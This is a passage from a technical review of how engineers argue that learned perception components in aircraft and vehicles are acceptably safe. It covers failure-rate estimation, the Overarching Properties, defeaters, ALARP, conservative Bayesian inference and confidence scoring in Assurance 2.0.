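failure rate = Σ (probability that an input falls in cell *i*) × (probability of misclassification within cell *i*)

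The assessment has four steps. Engineers divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate how often the system will receive inputs from each cell, using a dataset that represents real use. They then measure local robustness by sampling many slightly different inputs within each cell and counting the errors. Finally, they use the formula to combine the results and calculate an upper bound that allows for uncertainty in the estimates.

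In a simple demonstration, each input is a point on a square, and the cells form a 250 by 250 grid. The classifier has a test error of 1.8%. Its average error across the cells is 0.30%, but the estimated failure rate is 0.49%, because the points it gets wrong lie in an area that the system encounters often. Dong and colleagues report an upper bound of about 0.49%. Their formula gives this bound only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the bound is about 0.88%.

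The method depends on seven assumptions, of which two matter most for safety. One is that the dataset represents the conditions the component will meet in operation. This assumption often fails because developers collect balanced data. The stop-sign dataset has equal numbers of each sign for good reasons, but a car doesn't meet every sign equally often. Engineers would have to reweight the data using records of real driving.

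The method also assumes that the classifier does better than chance everywhere, so in a cell with no labelled data it takes the classifier's most common answer as correct. If the network consistently mistakes one kind of sign for another there, the assessment counts those mistakes as successes. A safety engineer most needs to find the regions where a network performs very poorly, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a strong one for networks that have such regions.

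The remaining assumptions are that engineers can estimate a safe cell size from existing data, that each cell has one correct label, that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. For images, a further assumption is that most of the uncertainty comes from sampling only some of the cells, which is unavoidable because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a simulated underwater vehicle, the researchers used another network to compress each 256-by-256-pixel image into eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from those numbers, and then tested small variations of a sample of images. The result provides evidence about performance on images close to those they already had, but much less about scenes that nobody had collected.

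Dong and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Training it to resist small image changes designed to mislead it lowered its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, a loss that may have outweighed the gain in robustness. Detecting this tradeoff requires both an ordinary test score and a robustness score.

The runway network estimates distances and angles instead of choosing labels, so engineers would first have to define what counts as a failure, perhaps a position error of more than 1 metre. Paul and colleagues say that how to quantify failure probabilities for such networks is still an open question.

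### What later work has changed

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) replaces the tiny cells with recognisable situations, such as a rainy, windy night. Each situation has its own estimate of how often the component fails, which engineers update with results from the field. The component can produce these results in "shadow mode", where it runs without controlling the vehicle. The overall estimate is an average of these estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

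CUBICS also shows which situations have too little evidence. With its usual settings for a pass-or-fail result, the uncertainty in a situation is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of observations. It is 100% with no observations, 25% after six and 2% after 98. Engineers can therefore distinguish situations where the component performs badly from those that haven't been tested enough. If the system can't determine with certainty whether it is raining, it can divide a new result between the rainy and dry situations.

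This is easier to put into a policy than a map of pixel cells, but it assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. The simulator tests of the taxiing aircraft cast doubt on that assumption, because networks performed very differently under the same labels of weather and time of day. Defining the situations more narrowly would help, but each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of situations and leaves less data for each.

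*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) stresses that the operational profile behind these estimates needs justified frequencies as well as a list of scenarios. It cites a language model that scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A simple weighted average would be 87% if nine in ten tasks were like the first test, but 59% if nine in ten were like the second. Salako and Muhammad point out that a vehicle's successive decisions are often related, so treating them as independent trials is at best an approximation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) adds that accurate failure rates for highly reliable components require large amounts of data.

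### From a reliable component to a safe system

If the underwater vehicle misclassifies an object, it can navigate erratically and then collide with a pipeline or cable. Dong and colleagues trace this path in a fault tree and use it to work out how reliable the classifier must be. Their mitigations include acoustic guidance and keeping a greater distance when the classifier is uncertain. Good mitigations may make a mediocre classifier acceptable, and even a very good classifier may need them.

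AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given. Its top argument includes the explicit assumption that engineers have correctly identified the requirements allocated to the component. If they calculated the 80-metre detection distance for dry roads but the car drives on ice, the detector can pass every test and the car will still stop too late. Paterson and colleagues therefore say that engineers must combine AMLAS with methods that cover the whole system.

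The car can also fail after a correct detection. Its detector passes signs to a database of limited size, which has to merge or discard some objects and might discard a stop sign before the car reaches it. On a motorway, the detector may correctly find a sign that applies only to drivers taking the exit, and the car may brake on the main carriageway.

Paterson and colleagues describe a similar problem in a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After clinical use began, its developers identified a hazard that was not in their original analysis. The system can correctly classify tissue as cancerous but mark too little of it on the map that the doctor sees, and this result would still pass a test of classification accuracy.

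## What argument leads from the evidence to acceptable risk?

Tests of a network, a brake or a monitor each cover one part of the aircraft, so engineers need an argument that combines the results to conclude that the risk of running off the runway is acceptable. They can trace each harm back through the safety architecture to its causes, or they can argue that a component has three general properties, called the Overarching Properties.

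### From consequences back to causes

Denney and Pai follow the bow-tie diagram from right to left. A consequence is acceptable if its residual risk meets its share of the target level of safety. That holds if every event that could lead to it is acceptably mitigated. For each event, the barriers must be operational and effective, and the causes must be as rare as stated. Engineers repeat this step until they reach the initiating causes, where they cite evidence for each probability.

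For the taxiing aircraft on a wet runway at dusk, the argument might look like this:

- Goal 1: At most one taxi in 100,000 ends in a sideways excursion.
  - Assumption: This is a fair share of the overall target for these conditions.
  - Assumption: The barriers fail independently.
  - Goal 2: Emergency braking is operational and works as often as stated.
    - Evidence: Braking tests and maintenance records.
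  - Goal 3: The aircraft exceeds its permitted offset no more often than stated.
    - Assumption: The argument includes every significant cause.
    - Goal 4: The controller malfunctions in at most 5% of taxis.
      - Assumption: The 5% figure, which has no data behind it in the example.
    - Goal 5: Runway markings are hidden in at most 5% of taxis.
      - Evidence: Records equivalent to 10 cases in 200 taxis.
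    - Goal 6: The prevention barriers are operational and work as often as stated.
      - Evidence: Tests of each barrier, including the 32 flight tests of the perception failover.
      - Assumption: The tests represent real operations.

Goal 2 needs maintenance records as well as test results because "operational" and "effective" are separate claims. A brake that works in every test does not help if someone has disconnected it. Because the architecture is layered, engineers can support Goal 2 or Goal 6 with the same kind of argument at the next level down.

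Goal 1 allows only 10 excursions per million taxis, so it fails with Denney and Pai's figure of about 16. The structure shows engineers that every path to an excursion passes through emergency braking, so reducing the brake's failure rate by three-eighths would be enough. Reducing offset exceedances by the same fraction, through a better failover or clearer runway markings, would also work.

The assumption about causes is harder to defend because neither of Denney and Pai's two causes covers a network that misreads clearly visible markings. A fuller argument would need another goal for that cause, supported by tests of the network. If such misreadings took the aircraft past its offset as often as the two listed causes combined, there would be about 32 excursions per million taxis instead of 16. Leaving out a cause makes the calculated risk too low, and checking the other goals would not reveal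 the omission.

The argument should also have a separate goal for independence. Neogi's outline of an argument for a system with a learned component includes a separate branch for independence, where engineers argue from the architecture that only certain components matter to the safety requirement. For the taxiing aircraft, the goal might be that no single cause can disable both the perception failover and the emergency brake. Engineers could support this goal by tracing which sensors, power supplies and software the two barriers share.

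### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

The Overarching Properties came out of a workshop that the US Federal Aviation Administration held in 2015. The aim was to find a few properties that would justify approving any product for use on an aircraft, however its developers had built it. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, gives three:

- Intent: The record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what its stakeholders need, including what the safety assessment and regulations require.
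- Correctness: The product does what the record specifies, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: Any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact.

A product can have some of these properties without the others. If the runway-alignment system met its specification but the specification gave the wrong runway width, the system would have Correctness but not Intent.

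According to Holloway, no one has conclusively demonstrated that the three properties are sufficient, so this is still an assumption. The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties. Case studies revealed deficiencies in those criteria, so the group turned to explicit arguments instead.

The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) criticises the properties as too abstract to be a complete and usable route to certification unless engineers refine them. Paul and colleagues offer one such refinement for a component made up of an input filter and a neural network that has finished training. In substance, their premises are:

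| Property | What engineers must show |
|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable |
| Intent | The development data suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples |
| Intent | The system does not use the network outside the scope of what stakeholders want |
| Correctness | Developers trained the network appropriately |
| Correctness | The qualification data represent the foreseeable operating conditions |
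| Correctness | The component meets its requirements on the qualification data, both after training and on the aircraft's hardware or a suitable substitute |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every potential failure condition of the component |
| Innocuity | Requirements on the component or the downstream system mitigate each one |

Paul and colleagues let engineers choose the evidence for each premise, with more rigour at higher design assurance levels. In their 2023 work on a level D backup power supply for flight recorders, they left out the premise about malicious or incorrect data because developers at that level don't usually have to review low-level requirements, and training data play a similar role for a network. The premise does apply to the runway-alignment example, which is at level A. That example's requirements would fail the first premise in the table because they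 omit the aircraft's sideways position.

Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, answer the complaint about abstraction with a list of case studies, five of which involve learned systems. For a network that monitors the battery in the flight-recorder power supply, engineers established Innocuity but could not fully show Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about how well the data represented real use. This result is useful because it identifies the missing evidence. However, in the 2023 form of the argument, Innocuity depends on the component meeting its requirements, so engineers who cannot fully show Correctness would need some other support for Innocuity.

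### Keeping the two sets of data apart

Engineers use development data to design, train and test the network, while a qualification team uses qualification data to check the finished component for certification. Paul and colleagues require development and qualification to be logically independent and to share no data. As in AMLAS, this stops developers from tuning the network to the final test. It also stops the qualification team from seeing the development data, which could bias them towards passing or failing the network.

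Under this rule, the 26,396 test images for the example runway network would probably count as development data, because the network's developers used them to evaluate it. A qualification team would need a new set of images, collected separately. The existing images came from a simulated camera taking one frame per second, so if engineers randomly divided the frames from one landing, very similar images could end up in both the development and qualification sets.

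The two sets must still be statistically similar because both should represent the same operating conditions. Separation therefore guards against tuning and bias, but not against conditions missing from both sets. If both contained only images of Grant County's runway, the network could pass qualification and then fail at an airport with different markings. Paul and colleagues note that the separation would not matter if the qualification data captured the operating conditions completely. Data cannot completely capture conditions that vary continuously, such as light and rain, so it can only be representative enough.

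### The gap in the Innocuity argument

In conventional software, engineers can look for code that no requirement calls for, such as an unused function in a reused library, and show that it does no harm. They cannot do this for a neural network, because they can't usually trace a requirement to particular parts of it. Paul and colleagues instead argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some part of the component could have an unacceptable impact, meaning one that would violate the system's safety assessment.
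2. Whatever the component does to cause that impact is a failure condition, by definition.
3. The safety assessment identifies every failure condition, so it includes this one.
4. Requirements on the component or the downstream system mitigate every identified failure condition, including this one.
5. The unacceptable impact therefore cannot occur, which contradicts the supposition.

The definition in step 2 is deliberately broad and includes a wrong answer to an ordinary image, even when the network is working as its developers expected. In the 2023 version, step 4 relied only on requirements for the component itself, and Paul and colleagues called the argument an "ad-hoc solution". They added downstream requirements for the runway-alignment system because a single perception unit cannot detect when its estimate is wrong.

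The logic works only if steps 3 and 4 hold without exception. Step 4 treats a mitigated failure as one that can no longer cause unacceptable harm, but mitigations can fail, as the taxiing aircraft's perception failover did in a quarter of its tests. Engineers therefore need to show that the risk left after each mitigation is acceptable, which again requires the probabilities in the safety architecture. They also need evidence that the component and the downstream system meet the relevant requirements.

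Step 3 needs a complete list of failure conditions, and Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove. The Overarching Properties framework offers little help, because it requires a safety assessment but performing one is outside its scope. Innocuity for a neural network therefore depends almost entirely on work that the properties do not cover.

Engineers could make the list nearly complete by describing failures in terms of outputs. A perception unit can send a wrong estimate, a late one or none at all, and it has few other ways to fail. But this makes step 4 much harder, because the mitigation for wrong estimates has to work whatever caused them. Comparing the three units, for example, would miss an error they shared. To rule out shared errors, engineers would need to know what could cause them, and the list of possible causes is open-ended.

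If the list is only probably complete, the proof by contradiction gives only a probable conclusion. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that the list is complete and, if it is, 98% sure that every mitigation is adequate. They can then be at least 93% sure that no part of the component has an unacceptable impact. The other 7% is not the probability of an accident, since a missing failure condition might be extremely rare. But the argument sets no limit on how often such a condition could occur.

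This matters most for catastrophic failures, where the usual limit is one in a billion flight hours. If there is a 5% chance that the list omits a catastrophic failure condition, and that condition would occur once in 50 million flight hours, its expected contribution alone would reach the limit. Even with 99% confidence that the list is complete, the omitted condition could occur no more than once in 10 million hours. Engineers would therefore still need evidence about how rare the unlisted failures are.

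The argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that the known failure conditions are acceptably mitigated. Engineers can strengthen the argument by adding protection that does not depend on the list of known conditions. For instance, a position sensor that uses no camera could reveal a wrong estimate from all three perception units, even if no one had foreseen the cause. Engineers can also search for conditions missing from the list. Paul and colleagues cite work by Späth and Daw that looks for unintended behaviour at unseen points within the network's operating conditions. A thorough search that finds nothing makes an omission less likely, but it can't rule one out.

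### Recording the doubts

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, builds such doubts into the argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote its templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, to cover autonomous systems with learned components. They had two systems in mind, a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass and a surveillance drone. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. To support it, engineers argue that the requirements capture all the necessary safety behaviour, that the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will continue to meet them.

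The templates cover five parts of this argument. The doubts in the last column are invented examples for the runway-alignment system.

| Template | What engineers argue | Possible doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | They are well-defined, complete and valid | No requirement covers sideways position |
| Hazard analysis | It identifies all relevant scenarios and potential controls | No one considered updating all three cameras at once |
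| Safety monitor | Guards on the environment, the system's health and its behaviour work together, with suitable recovery actions | Fog affects both the network and its monitor |
| Learned sensor | Trials and the development process justify confidence in it | All the trials used one runway |
| Adaptation | Changes are adequate, and engineers implement and deploy them correctly | Retraining for night landings makes the network worse by day |

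Each doubt is a defeater, a specific reason why a claim might be false or an inference might fail. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Suppose engineers claim that the emergency brake stops the aircraft in time. A test in which the aircraft ran off the runway would be a rebutting defeater. Learning that all the tests took place on dry pavement would be an undercutting defeater, because it would leave open whether the brake works on wet pavement.

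Engineers answer a defeater by adding evidence, changing the claim or explaining why the doubt does not apply. For the brake, they could test on wet pavement or limit operation to dry runways. In 2020, the Adelard team held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters, which helps because people often miss weaknesses in their own arguments. Tracking defeaters also takes effort, and NASA has funded further work on it, including *Defeater Cards* (2026).

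Bloomfield and colleagues agree that completeness is difficult to claim with absolute assurance, except in trivial cases. They ask for evidence that qualified people did the analysis, that it covers previously encountered hazards, and that each hazard needs no further requirements. A reviewer can examine this evidence, although past hazards are a limited guide to how a new kind of network might fail. The doubt about completeness also appears next to the claim it affects, so a reviewer is more likely to see it than if it were in a footnote.

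Engineers can also use defeaters with the Overarching Properties. Paul and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Späth and others that did so for three learned systems. The Overarching Properties apply to a finished product at the time of approval, and Holloway does not cover its continued airworthiness. The adaptation template fills this gap. If developers later retrain the runway network, they need an argument that the new version is still safe and that the aircraft has received the right version.

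### Below a target, or as low as reasonably practicable

The argument from consequences back to causes is complete when the risk meets its target. Under the UK defence policy that Adelard's templates follow, engineers typically have to show that the risk is both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). ALARP requires them to adopt any practicable measure that would reduce the risk further, even if the risk is already below the target. NASA's framework for space missions has a similar two-part test.

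Suppose the taxiing aircraft has 0.8 excursions per million taxis against a target of one. An engineer arguing only from the target could stop there, but one arguing that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable would have to consider further measures, such as a second position sensor that would halve the rate. If the fleet makes 10 million taxis over its life, the sensor would prevent four excursions. At an average cost of £1 million each in damage, delay and injury, the benefit would be £4 million.

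Under British safety practice, developers can normally reject a safety measure only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. They should therefore fit the sensors if the cost for the whole fleet is £2 million, but could reasonably refuse if it is £400 million. A cost of £6 million would be a weak reason to leave the sensors out.

An intolerable risk is unacceptable even if reducing it is impracticable. If the aircraft had five excursions per million taxis and there were no affordable way to reduce them, it would still miss the target, and the operator would have to restrict its use or keep it out of service. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that people may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from a traditional one, so a target taken from crewed aircraft might be too lenient.

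To show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, engineers first identify the possible controls and then decide which are practicable. The list of controls may also be incomplete. If engineers overlook a useful control, the aircraft may still meet its target, but it will be less safe than it could reasonably have been. Learned components make the list long, because developers can almost always collect more images, train another network or add a sensor. Bloomfield and colleagues give millions of miles of real-world testing as an example of a measure that would cost too much and take too long. Which controls are practicable can also change, since a sensor that is too expensive today may be affordable in a few years.

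A cost-benefit analysis can undervalue protection against unknown failures. If engineers count only the excursions in their bow-tie diagrams, a position sensor that uses no camera may appear to add little, because existing barriers already cover the listed causes. But its main benefit may come when the network fails for a reason no one listed. Engineers cannot calculate that benefit precisely, but if they leave it out, they value it at zero.

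## How much confidence is enough, and can it be measured?

Engineers who claim that the taxiing aircraft leaves the runway at most once in a million taxis are stating a risk. Their confidence is how sure they are that the claim is true. More testing can raise confidence from 80% to 95% without changing the claimed rate. A new mitigation can lower the rate but leave engineers less sure of the rate, because they have little experience with the design.

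Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have worked for decades on the assurance of computer-based systems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine risk and confidence in one formula:

overall risk = confidence × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − confidence) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose, in an invented example, that an aircraft's target is at most one excursion per million taxis. Engineers are 95% confident in an argument that the rate is 0.8 per million, but would expect 50 per million if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about 3.3 per million, including 2.5 from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Even if the claimed rate were zero, the risk would still be well above the target. To meet the target, engineers would have to raise their confidence to 99.6%, or add protection that works even if the argument is wrong.

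### How far testing can go

A system that fails with probability p on each use has a probability of (1 − p)^n of getting through n independent uses without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, engineers need enough failure-free trials that a system failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − 0.000001)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 million

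Three million taxis of six minutes each would take one aircraft 34 years of non-stop taxiing. A single failure would raise the number required to about 4.7 million. Catastrophic failure conditions are limited to one in a billion flight hours, for which the same calculation gives three billion hours. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses a more lenient standard, in which n hours without a failure give about an even chance of another n without one. Even by that standard, the test would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies of the system running at once.

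Testing each barrier separately takes far less work. In the earlier invented example, the barriers needed integrities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.98. Engineers could show each of these with 95% confidence in 29, 299 and 149 failure-free tests, or 477 in all. But their confidence that all three figures are right could be as low as 85%, and they would still need evidence that the barriers fail independently.

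Small samples also leave a wide margin of error. The 32 flight tests of the perception failover show only, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is at most about 41%. At that rate, hidden markings would get past the failover about 60% more often than Denney and Pai's figures suggest.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and represent the real conditions of use. A thousand taxis on one clear evening share light and weather, so they provide much less information than a thousand spread over a year. Rare conditions are especially hard to sample. In an account of his work at the research institute SRI, Rushby mentions a set of driving scenarios in which 26 scenarios covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while the other half required 5,287. The calculations also assume that the system stays the same throughout. If developers retrain the network after two million taxis,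 they have to start counting again or explain why the earlier results still apply.

### Starting with some confidence

The 95% in these calculations means that a system at or above the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time, which is not the same as a 95% probability that this system is below the limit. To get that probability, engineers have to state how confident they were before testing. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them do this without making strong assumptions.

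Suppose that careful development and analysis have made engineers confident, with probability c, that a system has no dangerous faults. If it does have some, it fails with probability q on each use. After m uses without failure, the probability of another n is:

P = [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^(m+n)] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^m]

Engineers rarely know q, but Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo showed that they can assume its worst possible value and calculate a chance of survival that is guaranteed not to be too high. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have appeared in the first m uses, and one that almost never causes a failure would probably not appear in the next n. The worst fault lies between these. For c = 0.9 and n = 10m, it causes about one failure in every 4m uses. Even under this assumption, the system has a 93% chance of surviving the next n uses, ten times as many as engineers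 have already observed.

Most of this figure comes from the prior confidence. If c is only 0.5, the guaranteed chance drops to about 60%, and with no prior confidence there is no useful guarantee. Rushby's rule of thumb for that case is that m uses without failure give weak confidence that the next m will also be free of failure.

Aircraft makers don't need assurance for the whole life of a fleet on the first day. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that about 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate at the start, when only a few aircraft are flying. Experience from those aircraft then supports the next tenfold increase, and five such steps would take the fleet past a billion hours. Each step assumes that no critical failure has occurred and that neither the software nor its conditions of use have changed.

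Conservative Bayesian inference is hard to apply to a neural network, because no one can be 90% confident that a network has no dangerous faults when its developers expect it to misread some images. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that learned components are too opaque to understand as well as such confidence requires. They would instead surround a network with simpler, conventionally engineered guards and claim little or no confidence in the network itself. Engineers could then apply the method to the guards. This approach works well for an emergency brake triggered by satellite positioning, but less well for a guard that needs its own learned component to detect the runway.

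For self-driving cars, Rushby suggests a target of five fatal accidents per billion miles, half the rate for human drivers in the US. At 20 miles an hour, this is one in 10 million hours, a hundred times less strict than the limit for aircraft. But he finds that developers rely mainly on simulated and real miles. Without the prior confidence, each of those miles supports confidence in only about one more.

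### Assurance 2.0

Prior confidence has to come from an argument, and Bloomfield and Rushby set out a stricter way of building one in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want the argument to be indefeasible, meaning that engineers have searched thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Engineers can stop when the argument meets this standard. The 2024 paper on confidence applies the standard mainly to conventional systems, such as flight controls.

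Engineers first separate what they measured from what they want to conclude. For the perception failover, "24 of 32 flight tests succeeded" is a measured claim, while "the failover works in at least 75% of taxis in these conditions" is a useful one. Inferring the second from the first can be a serious mistake. In the Second World War, the US Army Air Force found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselages of returning aircraft but only 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines needed the armour rather than the fuselage, because aircraft hit in the engines had not come back to be counted.

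Engineers then ask how well the evidence discriminates between the claim and its opposite. One measure, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, is:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Suppose the claim is that a network can tell when the aircraft is more than 2 metres off centre. A perfect score in normal taxiing has a weight close to zero, because even the network that missed nearly every violation in the overcast test would have achieved it. If a good network passes a test with many violations 95% of the time and a bad one passes it 5% of the time, a pass has a weight of about 1.3, the base-10 logarithm of 95/5.

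Repeating a successful test adds little by this measure, because another success is likely whether or not the claim is true. Success on images from a different airport would be better evidence for the runway-alignment network, because a network that had learned the peculiarities of Grant County's runway would probably fail on them.

### Closing the gaps in the argument

In Assurance 2.0, each step of reasoning should be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. A step from "we have mitigated hazards A, B and C" to "the system is safe" is not deductive, because there may be a hazard D. Engineers make it deductive by adding a side-claim that A, B and C are the only hazards that matter, alone or in combination.

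As support for the side-claim, Bloomfield and Rushby would accept evidence that competent people had diligently applied a recognised method of hazard analysis. For a learned component, such evidence may still leave considerable doubt, as it did in the Innocuity argument.

Engineers also search for defeaters, or doubts about the argument, sometimes by building a countercase that argues the system is unsafe. This guards against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports existing beliefs. If a doubt proves mistaken, engineers keep the explanation for later reviewers. If a doubt remains but its risk is small enough, they can accept it as a residual doubt instead of changing the argument or the system.

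Until engineers resolve a defeater, their software marks the claim that the defeater challenges, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported. The software does not mark these claims as false, because a claim can be true even if the argument for it is flawed.

### Recording the doubts that remain

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by risk. A significant doubt is above the threshold for concern, so engineers must treat it as a defeater and deal with it. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of warnings from an automated code checker that a person has to review: "10 might be OK, but not 100." A group of minor doubts is manageable if its total risk stays below the threshold. A doubt is negligible if even many similar ones would not matter.

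For the taxiing aircraft, a minor doubt might be that a reviewer misjudged one of eight such warnings in the braking software. The policy entry would record the claim it affects, its worst consequence, its estimated likelihood, the maximum number of similar doubts, and the person who accepted it. A significant doubt would be that all the runway-alignment images come from one airport. This could lead to a catastrophic failure, so no one should be able to accept it by signing a form.

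*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI models and adds a category for doubts about circumstances outside the developer's control. For an aircraft, such a circumstance might be a change in runway lighting that no one reports to the manufacturer.

Calculated confidence can inform the decision about whether a system is adequately safe, but a person still has to make it. Bloomfield's 2024 slides for NCC Group, which owns Adelard, describe a short statement in which an evaluator makes this judgement from the case and other documents.

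### Scoring an argument

A number can make a judgement clearer. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, when people understood "fair chance" in different ways. But they also mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather.

One way to score an argument is with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain statements in which each statement's probability depends on those leading to it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, for example, build one from a fault tree and the safety argument, with variables that include data appropriateness, model robustness and test coverage.

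Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 example models a software test. The result depends on whether the software is correct and whether the test oracle, which decides if each output is right, is reliable. Both depend on the specification. In the model, correct software passes 98.5% of the time and incorrect software passes 33% of the time, so passing is fairly weak evidence that the software is correct. If engineers test only when they are confident that the specification is testable, the pass rate for incorrect software falls to 13%.

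But the probabilities printed in the example give about 14%, not 33%. To get 33%, the chance that a bad oracle passes incorrect software would have to be 86% instead of the printed 30%. Bloomfield and Rushby say the example's numbers are invented, so the error does no harm there. In a real case, one wrong entry in a table could make a test look more than twice as likely to miss a fault as it really is, or half as likely.

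Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. For the claim that the perception failover is adequate, they might assign 0.6 to "yes", 0.1 to "no" and 0.3 to "don't know". The belief in the claim is 0.6 and its plausibility is 0.9, which is everything not assigned to "no". This distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence on both sides, whereas a single probability of 0.6 could mean either. Subjective logic, a related method, uses values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. Researchers are still developing these methods, for example in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) and *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026).

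### Implausible results

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, NASA report, 2016; journal article, 2017) examined 12 methods for scoring confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related approaches, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each method's example, then changed it slightly to see whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 methods. Two of the other three had no example that they could reproduce.

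Graydon and Holloway considered a system with 21 hazards and good evidence for controlling each. When they replaced the evidence for one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence, the score for the whole safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence for the other hazards offset it. When they relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system, the score dropped to 0.08.

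Another method calculated 89.5% confidence that a system was safe, based partly on 85% confidence that its hazard list was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. An engineer who thought the hazard analysis was almost certainly incomplete would still have received a reassuring score.

Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the input probabilities and, in most cases, no rule for deciding whether a score was high enough. They found little evidence that the methods work. One experiment compared a method's results with the judgements of 31 students, but its designers also used the students' answers to calibrate the method. They propose stronger tests, which would check whether different people get similar scores for the same argument, whether different sound arguments about the same system score similarly,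 and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

### The case for keeping the numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these methods fail because they use one calculation to decide both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, people first check the logic and resolve the defeaters, so they would reject an argument with bad evidence for one of its 21 hazards before calculating confidence. They then multiply confidence in the supporting claims by confidence in the side-claim. If engineers are 90% confident in the supporting claims and 85% confident in the side-claim that the hazard list is complete, the result is 76.5%.

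Their 2025 report also replaces their earlier, simpler rules, which gave very low scores to large arguments, with rules that depend on how the claims are related. The table shows how much the choice of rule affects the result for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and their relationship is unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
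| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply the conditional confidences (90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average, weighted by importance (50%, 30% and 20%) | 86.5% |
| The strongest covers everything that the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each independently addresses the same doubts | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

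Someone who wants a high score can therefore get one by claiming that the supporting evidence is diverse. Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by treating independence as a side-claim. If testing and code analysis separately give 95% and 90% confidence, together they give 99.5%, but only 89.5% if engineers are 90% confident that the two are adequately diverse and independent. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so engineers can lower their score by adding evidence.

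Averaging can still hide a weak claim that has passed the logical check. If confidence is 95% for 19 of 20 equally important hazards and 60% for the other, the average is 93%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the score is not very sensitive to one claim among many, but expect engineers to notice the weak claim when they look at the individual figures. A policy can ensure that weak claims are noticed by setting a minimum confidence for each claim as well as for the whole argument.

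Bloomfield and Rushby's reply deals with the published counterexamples, but not with all of Graydon and Holloway's criticisms. The input figures are still expert judgements, and no one has shown that higher scores predict fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute values and recommend using scores to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would help. They also report little enthusiasm for quantitative methods among practitioners. Adelard's *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows a simpler approach, in which engineers address the defeaters until they judge confidence to be "adequate".

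### Reducing the uncertainty itself

Scoring a weak argument more accurately does not make it stronger. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine the causes of uncertainty in arguments about autonomous systems that use AI. They aim to close the gaps that keep these systems from reaching integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems.

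They recommend causal models of the system and its environment, to guide testing and to support more rigorous claims that the safety requirements are complete and consistent. For the runway-alignment system, such a model might show that rain makes the pavement reflective, that low sun then creates bright patches, and that these patches remain when the software shrinks the image. Engineers could then see that they need a requirement and a test for low sun on a wet runway, even if they had already tested each condition separately.

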